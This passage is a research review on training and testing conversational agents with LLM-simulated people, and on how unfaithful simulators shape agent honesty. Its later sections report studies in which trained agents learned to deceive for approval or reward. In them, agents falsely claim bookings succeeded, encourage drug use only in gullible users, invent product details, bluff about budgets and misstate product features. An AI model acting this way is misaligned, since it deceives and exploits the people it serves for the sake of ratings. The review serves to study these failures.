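Studies disagree on whether larger or more capable models play people more faithfully, largely because they measure different skills. Hu and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among eight models, scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. But in the τ-bench study, fidelity rose with general ability only among GPT models, and Mehri and colleagues found steady improvement with size only in the Gemma and gpt-oss families. Yi and colleagues found that a model's rank as a chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains. For example, GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth as a chatbot.

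Grief-Albert and colleagues convincingly reconcile these results. They distinguish estimating a population, such as stating what percentage of people would choose each answer, from emulating it by answering as one person at a time. Among the post-trained Olmo models, the 32-billion-parameter model was better at estimation than the 7-billion-parameter model, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.285, but worse at emulation, with an error of 0.427 compared with 0.372.

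Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models for percentages, so their strongest results mostly concern estimation. A developer could reasonably ask a capable model what share of buyers would walk away at £5,800. But if the same model played two hundred buyers, they might not walk away at the rate it estimated.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help, even with estimation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 out of 100 without it and 39.5 with it. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often rely on rules of thumb.

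Binz and colleagues found that with each generation of the Qwen family, the base models became better at predicting people, but post-training took away more of that ability. Developers of the largest models rarely release the base versions, so outside researchers can't easily check whether the same is true of those models.

### Which causes predict which faults?

Post-training that rewards courtesy would be expected to make models play agreeable people, as would safety training if it makes self-interest hard to play. Models also have nothing to lose, which makes conceding easier. A prompt that contains the whole task should have a slightly different effect, making the simulated customer forthcoming and easy to serve, though that customer may still refuse to pay anything above the limit in the prompt.

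Some of the causes could make simulated people more gullible than real ones, and others less. A model that readily accepts a change of subject may also accept a seller's false assurance, and a simulated buyer has little reason to check it because it has no money to lose. But post-training also rewards correct answers, and safety training teaches models to recognise fraud, so a simulated nurse may spot a lie about a timing belt that a real nurse would miss. This would help explain why simulated people fall for few scams.

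Post-training is the most direct reason to expect simulated people to be alike, and the experiments support this prediction well. The other causes would add to the similarity. Two hundred simulated buyers with the same instructions start out alike, safety training may remove the most dishonest of them, and none has an overdraft or a bad memory to make it act differently from the others.

How agreeable simulated people are after post-training depends on what developers reward. If developers reward correcting mistakes more than courtesy, a simulator may argue too much, as some of the newest models do when they play WildChat users. The people those models play could still be too much alike, with every simulated buyer raising the same objection.

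## Do agents trained with simulated people work well with real ones?

Training with simulated people can make an agent better with real ones, but in the most direct test it helped only when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. People liked an assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator no better than the same assistant before that training. The people in that test wanted a chatbot's help with writing. None of the studies below compares simulators for an agent that bargains with real people.

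### The simulated person as the agent's environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines what happens after the agent acts. For an agent in a conversation, that is mostly the other person. When a seller agent messages a buyer, the buyer's reply becomes part of the situation the seller faces next. Mathematically, the buyer is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action.

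Role-playing simulators tend to reply in predictable ways, so an agent trained with them meets few of the situations it would face with real people. If simulated car buyers nearly always let an evasive answer pass, the agent rarely practises with one who asks again. It may also overfit, learning habits that work only with that simulator.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far results in simulation can differ from results with people:

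|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δ_i

J is the agent's expected total reward, R_max is the largest reward possible in one turn, and H is the number of turns. δ_i measures how much the simulated and real replies differ at turn i, counting from 0. An early error gets more weight because it affects every turn after it. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, so doubling the conversation from five turns to ten nearly quadruples the possible gap.

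This is a worst case. With ten turns and a δ of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 2), the formula gives a limit of 27.5 times R_max, although the gap can never exceed 20 times R_max. If the agent receives a reward only at the end, as in most of the experiments below, the same reasoning gives a limit proportional to the number of turns, not its square. The formula also applies only to a fixed agent, whereas an agent in training changes and may move towards whatever behaviour the simulator wrongly rewards.

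### One assistant, several simulators

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues, tests how much the choice of simulator matters. The researchers trained copies of one small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. Each simulated user had a goal taken from a real WildChat conversation, and conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two language models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average score was its reward. The scoring models could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. One training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

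All the simulators in the main comparison were built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was a role-player that wrote every user message itself, with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A second role-player started from the real user's opening message and wrote only the later ones. A third did the same but also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. Suh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned simulator on what users wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and it also started from real opening messages.

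They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one. The conversation continued from that reply. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
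| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

("Untrained" means the original chat model, without this extra training.) The fine-tuned simulator had a clear but modest benefit, since people still preferred the other assistant in about two choices out of five. Participants often described the replies from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary.

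Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference in the study with people, because the role-player also invented its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator began with real ones. In the side-by-side format, each assistant often continued a conversation partly written by the other, so the study measures which reply people prefer at each turn, not how a whole conversation with one assistant would go. Each simulator trained only one assistant of this size, so the intervals in the table cover variation among the participants' choices but not variation between training runs.

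### Openings, personas and size

Suh and colleagues tested more of the simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that they had not used in training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation. Three language models that did not supply the reward then check the reply against about eleven requirements.

| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
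|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

In the study with people, the simulators differed in both their opening messages and their later ones. These results help separate the two effects. Real openings accounted for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. When both simulators used real openings, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned one still won 60.0% of the time, so the later messages matter too.

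Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. A developer who has some real messages but not enough to fine-tune a simulator might therefore gain more by using those messages as openings than by writing personas.

WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because both come from WildChat and so represent the same kind of user. This is less of a concern for the writing study, whose participants came from a recruitment site.

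A larger simulator helped only when it learned from real messages. With personas and real openings, the original role-player, with 14 billion parameters, produced an assistant that met 57.7% of the requirements. A newer one with 32 billion raised this to 59.2%, a difference too small to be reliable. Among fine-tuned simulators, the figure rose from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion, and only the last increase was clearly more than noise. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like the users it plays, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how real users write.

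The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with the plain role-player, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. In maths and coding, the difference wasn't statistically significant. A more realistic user doesn't make a small model better at finding the right answer to a maths problem. Writing help depends more on finding out what the person wants, as does selling a car, so the choice of simulator could matter a good deal for an agent that negotiates. But the users and assistants in the experiment had no opposing interests, and the assistants had no tools. The assistants were also very small by current standards, so it is uncertain how much a frontier model, which may already cope with awkward users, would gain.

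### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Developers can check an agent for overfitting without recruiting people by testing it with simulators that weren't used in its training. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulator, including one that was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations and not used to train any of the assistants. The scores are rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
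|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The choice of simulator makes little difference in the first row, but in the last row the assistant trained with the plain role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator are nearly ten points apart. The gap also tends to widen as a conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with the role-player that had real openings. Both did worse in longer conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, but the scores of the assistant trained with the role-player fell much faster.

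These tests ranked the assistants correctly but overstated how much training had helped. Even with the unfamiliar simulator in the last row, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12 points more than the untrained one, yet people saw no difference between them. One likely reason is that the two models judging this test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant had learned to give answers they scored highly. On WildBench, which used other judges, its advantage was much smaller.

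*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user with one trained with the researchers' own 9-billion-parameter simulator, built from human conversations. The researchers then tested both agents on eight kinds of task with nine other simulators. The agent trained with the specialised simulator did better with all nine, including GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. This is good evidence that training with an off-the-shelf model makes an agent less adaptable, but the tests don't show how either agent would do with people.

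Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent completes 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with human customers, and 82.4% to 84.4% when three of the newest general-purpose models play the customer. The human figure is the same as in the earlier τ-bench study, which used a GPT-5.2 agent. If it was taken from that study, part of the gap is due to a better agent rather than easier customers.

There is some evidence that agents trained with role-playing simulators can work with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that tests with real people confirmed the results of UserRL, a training system in which language models play the users in tasks such as persuasion and travel planning. This doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues, because an agent can learn something useful from an unrealistic user and still learn less than it would from a realistic one.

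### Realism or variety?

Researchers ran into a similar problem years earlier with cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to make and serve as many soups as they can. Some agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play), some with a population of similar agents, and some with a simple model that imitated human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent.

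The agents trained without a model of people worked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with humans. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept bumping into their human partner until that person gave way. The agent trained with the imitation model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated partner couldn't do.

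Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go, and Carroll and colleagues explain why it can work there but fail in a cooperative kitchen game. If an agent prepares for the best possible opponent in a purely competitive game, a real opponent's mistakes can only help it, whereas a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game hurt both players. In their example, an agent that counts on a perfect partner aims for 8 points and gets 1.

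A car sale has elements of both games. The seller gains if the buyer makes a mistake about the price, but both sides lose if a misunderstanding ruins a deal that would have suited them. The protection that competition offers also depends on practice against strong opponents, so a hard bargainer could exploit an agent that has practised only with buyers who concede easily.

Another possible explanation for Carroll and colleagues' result is that the imitation model behaved more erratically and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work made it more plausible. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied population of self-play agents, including saved copies from earlier stages of their training. With human partners, this agent scored higher than one trained with a model of people,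 and those partners preferred it.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent scored highest of six with 73 human players in two kitchens that were new to it, although four of its rivals had trained in them. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, and it coordinated less well with other agents without this feature, so variety wasn't the only reason for its success. None of the rivals in the test with people had trained with a model of human play, so the result doesn't show that variety is better than human data.

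We therefore can't tell whether the fine-tuned chatbot user helped because it was realistic or because it was varied. The personas were partly a test of variety and added little, but there were only a few, all played by the same model. Realism probably matters more in conversation than in Overcooked. A cook in the game has only six actions, so a mixed population of artificial cooks may happen to do most of what people do. Artificial buyers are much less likely to produce everything a real buyer might write, especially as different language models play people so similarly.

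### Learning to negotiate without a simulated opponent

The most impressive result with real counterparties comes from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that phones hotel managers to persuade them to lower their room prices. They trained it with Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO) and compared it with the platform's existing system in 9,653 real conversations. The share of hotels that responded after the agent's first utterance rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%, which Zeng and colleagues say is comparable to human negotiators.

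This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a negotiator that works with real people. It isn't evidence that simulated opponents are good enough, because no simulated manager answered the model in the training the paper describes. The model received the history of a call, wrote the next reply and got a reward for that reply alone.

The reward drew heavily on human judgement. Its main part was a model trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies. Language experts annotated 3,178 of these and professional negotiators 1,211. Another 1,991 began as model answers covering the whole sales procedure, and negotiators later expanded them into comparisons. Business experts collected the remaining 252 from live calls. In one example, a hotel has rejected a price of 140 yuan. The better reply acknowledges the manager's concern and gives a reason for a lower price before proposing 152,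 while the worse one just proposes 152.

A language-model judge and a set of automatic rules then adjust the score:

total reward = R · (1 ± E / 100)

R is the score from the model trained on human preferences. E is the combined score from the judge and the rules, limited to between −100 and 100. The sign in the formula depends on R, so that a positive E raises the total and a negative E lowers it. If E is −50, a reply with an R of 2 gets a total of 1, and a reply with an R of −2 gets −3. When the agent made a mistake in live calls, such as using the internal term "work-order", the team could add a rule against it and continue training.

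The existing system was an older design that classifies what the caller wants, so some of the improvement over it may come simply from using a modern language model. In a fairer comparison, three experts rated replies in 30 real conversations. They gave the REPO agent 4.63 out of 5, the same model without this training 3.43, and a version trained with another reinforcement-learning method 4.30. These ratings don't measure how the negotiations turned out. A higher rate of agreement also doesn't show that the agent was honest. In one reply that the paper praises, the agent tells a hotel that several nearby competitors have cut their prices, although according to its instructions it knows only the target price and the current price.

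An agent trained on fixed histories never has to deal with the consequences of what it says. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting errors can build up over a conversation, just as a simulator's errors can. A small model learned maths tutoring better from live conversations with a plainly prompted simulator (89.3% correct) than from fixed histories (85.0%). In document editing, however, the model trained with that simulator scored 26.1 on a measure of overlap with the intended text, worse than with fixed histories (33.8) or no training (32.2). Using a simulator with further training led to better results on both tasks (91.5% and 34.6). Wang and colleagues describe that simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but it learned from conversations produced by a larger simulator, and the experiment didn't test the agents with people.

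Fliggy's agent may have avoided this weakness because its task was narrow. The calls used for evaluation averaged about eight utterances, which left little time for errors to build up, and the agent followed a set procedure. People who negotiate with hotels for a living had also shown it what a good reply looks like, and its failures in live calls led to corrections. The car-selling agent would have fewer of these advantages, since a private sale can take days and has no standard script.

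Suh and colleagues propose a compromise between fixed histories and full simulation, in which training starts partway through a real conversation and simulates only the next few turns. This would limit how far the simulator's errors could spread. It would also address a weakness of fine-tuned simulators, which become less reliable as the agent steers conversations away from their training data. The drawback is that the agent would learn only from short-term effects. If a frank answer about rust puts the buyer off at first but wins their trust ten messages later, training on two simulated turns at a time would capture only the buyer's initial reaction.

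## What do unfaithful counterparts teach about honesty, persuasion and harm?

### When does a lie pay? An invented example

Suppose the hatchback has been in an accident and the agent tells a buyer that it hasn't. In this invented example, the lie earns the agent 10 points if the buyer believes it and costs 20 if the buyer catches it. If p is the probability that the buyer believes it, the average result is

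10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If a lie gains an agent 10 points when a buyer believes it and loses 20 when the buyer doesn't, the agent breaks even when buyers believe the lie two thirds of the time. With simulated buyers who believe it 90% of the time, the agent gains an average of 7 points. With real buyers who believe it 55% of the time, the agent would lose an average of 3.5. If an honest answer is worth 0, the agent learns from the simulator to tell a lie that would hurt its principal with real buyers.

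The simulator's error matters here because the rates at which simulated and real buyers believe the lie fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If real buyers believed it 75% of the time, the simulator would overstate the gain from lying (7 points instead of 2.5), but lying would produce a net gain with both real and simulated buyers.

The penalty for being caught lying matters as much as how the buyer behaves. If the agent loses nothing when a buyer catches the lie, its average gain is 10p, so it gains from lying as long as any buyer believes it. A more realistic simulated buyer would then change the size of that gain, but the agent would still learn to lie.

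A simulated buyer can also be too suspicious. Suppose the agent truthfully says that a car has a new timing belt, and earns 6 points if the buyer believes it and nothing otherwise. The claim earns 4.8 points on average with real buyers who believe it 80% of the time, but only 0.3 with a simulated buyer who believes it 5% of the time. The agent then has almost no reason to mention the belt, and real buyers miss something they would like to know.

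Matching the average isn't enough either. The 55% could come from a trusting fifth of buyers who believe the lie 95% of the time and the rest, who believe it 45% of the time. Lying to everyone still loses 3.5 points on average, but lying only to the trusting fifth gains 8.5. If an agent can identify trusting buyers from their messages, it could learn to lie only to them.

Each experiment below tests only part of the example. A full test would require training one agent with credulous buyers and another with realistic ones, then counting the lies each tells real people.

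### Singling out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent learns to identify the people on whom bad behaviour works. They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held short conversations, the users rated each one with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest and lowest rated conversations. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

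In one setting, a user wants to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as though nothing had gone wrong.

This result hardly depends on the simulated traveller being gullible. A sensible traveller who couldn't see the error would also believe the chatbot, at least until no ticket arrived. The simulated traveller's flaw is that it gives its rating before then.

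Gullibility matters more in the therapy setting, where users describe a temptation such as drug use. Williams and colleagues first had every user reward the chatbot for encouraging the behaviour, which they considered unrealistic. They then limited these rewards to a minority of "gameable" users, whose written backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still target gameable users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

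All the users were simulated. Llama 3 8B supplied most of the ratings and the users' later messages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations. In a third setting, where users ask whether to try something harmful, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the ratings because Llama wasn't realistic enough. They wrote the vulnerability into the simulation, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. They reply that their result holds as long as a small minority of such users exists. That is a good argument that the danger is real, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm to expect.

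If a developer leaves the vulnerable 2% out of training, the chatbot gets no reward for exploiting them. But if the developer also leaves them out of the tests, a chatbot that learned to exploit such people elsewhere will look safe. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity on the chatbot that targeted the 2%, and it scored no differently from the original model.

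Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

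Later evidence suggests that real users also reward some harmful behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or decisions, received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. When the distortion seemed to have happened, the share was still above usual for distorted beliefs about reality, but well below usual for distorted value judgements and actions.

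That difference makes sense, since people who act on bad advice may come to regret it, whereas people with a false belief usually don't know it's false. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is closer to the car sale because the agent has something to sell. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions from the same source, such as an Amazon product description, and was told to stay faithful to it. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers chose the version they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's written comments.

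The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate in contests with the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether a pitch misrepresented the product and whether a statement or post contained figures that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Gain | Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
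| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception usually rose along with success, but from a low level. El and Zou report a 14.0% increase in misrepresentation for the first row, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 in the test. Their abstract pairs this increase with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The increase was much larger in Qwen's social media posts, with unsupported figures in about 17 posts before training and 49 after, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

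The results don't show that deception persuaded the simulated customers. With the first training method, Qwen misrepresented products more often (1.43% of pitches, up from 0.91%), but its sales hardly changed. In one pitch from the second method, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The customers may have liked that detail, or they may have liked a more vivid style that came with invented details.

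GPT-4o mini played all the customers, with personas that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each customer had to buy one of two products after reading the pitches, and couldn't ask questions, check claims or return the purchase. The experiment therefore resembles the no-penalty version of the invented example. Even a shrewd customer couldn't have known what the watch case was made of, so the result depends more on customers' inability to check than on their gullibility.

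Which harms increase also depends on who is in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains in appeal were about as large as before or larger, but not every kind of harm increased. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but unsupported figures in campaign statements didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

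El and Zou's study is unusually useful because they tested people as well as simulated customers. Participants compared descriptions of 49 products that Llama had written before and after training, and chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the simulator predicted people's average preference very well. The evidence is a little weaker than the study's statistics suggest, because El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent although only 38 people made them.

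This test can't show whether people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have misrepresented the product, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they noticed anything false. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), rival agents bid for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o, which saw only their public statements. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, without reinforcement learning. When the prompt allowed deception, one revision raised the share of bids that Qwen3-Max won from 12% to 56%, and the model made false claims more often.

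However, revision had little room to make the agents less honest. Before any revision, and without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-message bids. The client couldn't look up a bidder's record and faced no consequences for hiring a contractor who couldn't do the work. Ying and colleagues tested no human clients, who might have asked for references.

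### Learning to haggle

Negotiation raises a different question about honesty, because many people regard a bluff about one's limit as part of haggling. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer, Qwen3-30B, against a seller played by the same model. Both had private limits, and the program prevented the seller from accepting less than its cost. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

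reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

The buyer got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

The buyer's strategy went through four phases. It first learned to open with much lower offers. These became so low that negotiations stalled and fewer ended in deals, so it moderated its openings. In the longest phase, it lowered its offers again but kept talking for longer, and about 90% of negotiations with room for a deal ended in one. The buyer had learned from the simulated seller's refusals how far it could push the price down.

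In tests with products it hadn't seen, the trained buyer took 84% of the available surplus in completed deals, compared with 24% before training and 44% for GPT-5.4. Its share fell to 41% when GPT-5.4 played an unfamiliar seller, though GPT-5.4 as a buyer got only 18%. Liu and colleagues tested only simulated sellers, and agents trained in simulation often do worse with people than such tests suggest.

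In one pair of transcripts, the buyer bargained for a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50 and then $56, which it truthfully called its maximum budget. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher. That's my best offer," although its budget allowed $26 more. The seller accepted, and the reward was about 0.79.

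The formula has no term for truthfulness, so the buyer gained by replacing a true statement about its limit with a false one. This is only one example, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the buyer misstated its budget. The seller also bluffed, saying it couldn't go below $30 although its cost was less than $24.

A human seller might have ignored an offer of $10 for a $70 cologne, or refused to deal with the same buyer again. The simulated seller could walk away, but it never learned the buyer's real budget, and each product was a separate episode, so the training never penalized a bluff that worked. We can only infer whether this would carry over to a worse lie, such as inventing a cheaper car or denying an accident.

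Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer with sellers that were insulting, stubborn or desperate. The buyer took 70% of the surplus from sellers prompted to beg and sound sad, while GPT-5.4 took 42%. The researchers present this as resistance to manipulation, which is fair if the desperation is a ploy. But a car owner who needs rent money could write the same messages, and the buyer would earn the same reward for exploiting that owner as for seeing through a trick. A developer who wants the agent to treat the two cases differently has to build that difference into the reward.

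### Damage that the simulation doesn't record

An agent can also harm people without saying anything false. In simulation, the developer sees this harm only if the simulated person complains, becomes confused or suffers a later loss that affects the score. Simulated customers tend to complain too little. They can also rate an agent too generously, as the τ-bench study found with GPT-5.1.

Medical advice is one area where simulated people understand too much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

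The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, and then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using chatbots | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

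Information got lost in both directions between people and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out details the chatbot needed, and only seven of those people supplied more later. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and people often left the right condition out of their final answer.

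The simulated patients lost much less. They chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbots did alone. They also varied far less than people. Each combination of chatbot and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. If the simulation had predicted people's success perfectly, a line fitted to the two sets of results would have had a slope of 1. For the level of care, the three chatbots' slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value there.

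Such errors can hide serious harm. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If simulated patients all describe their symptoms similarly, a developer may never see the wording that leads to the dangerous reply.

The chatbots date from 2024, and current ones know more medicine. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help people more or only widen the gap between what a chatbot knows and what its users get from it. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, without the fear or pain of a real illness. The study shows that tests with simulated patients can give misleading results. It doesn't cover training, but an agent trained with such forthcoming patients would probably get little practice in asking about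 symptoms that real patients forget to mention.

The last kind of hidden harm comes after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two times at which a simulated customer could judge a shopping assistant. The customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see which of three products have it, but the customer has to ask. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, and the researchers trained smaller Llama models on its preferences.

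They scored the true outcome separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When customers judged the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true outcome fell below zero. In one example, the assistant said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers judged the assistant only after learning whether their purchase had the feature, satisfaction and the true outcome both rose. With this training, the assistant in the same example said none of the televisions had 8K.

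An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by lying, but it can't change the product the customer receives. The same model played the customer both times, so the improvement came from showing it the outcome rather than from making it harder to deceive. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people, who got better outcomes from the assistant trained with delayed judgements and were more satisfied with it.

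This is the clearest demonstration that leaving out later consequences can teach an agent to deceive. It suggests letting the simulated nurse in the car sale drive the car for a few imaginary months before she rates the seller. But hidden rust is harder to account for than a missing feature, which is easy to look up in a product table. Rust may take years to matter, and a simulation can include only the consequences that the developer anticipates or the model predicts.

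### Would a perfectly faithful buyer make the agent honest?

The main objection to relying on fidelity is that real people can be deceived too. If real buyers believed the lie in the invented example 80% of the time, buyers in a perfectly faithful simulation would believe it just as often. The lie would earn 4 points on average, and the agent would correctly conclude that lying raises its score.

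The best evidence for this objection comes from a study with human participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

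The experiment doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use information quickly, so the errors may be a by-product of making a lot of claims. Either way, a developer who trains an agent only to persuade could well make it less accurate, even if the simulated public is flawless.

An unrealistic listener can help teach a model honesty. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied conversations such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. They did not instruct the simulated listener to suspect deception. In the mathematical version, the listener takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

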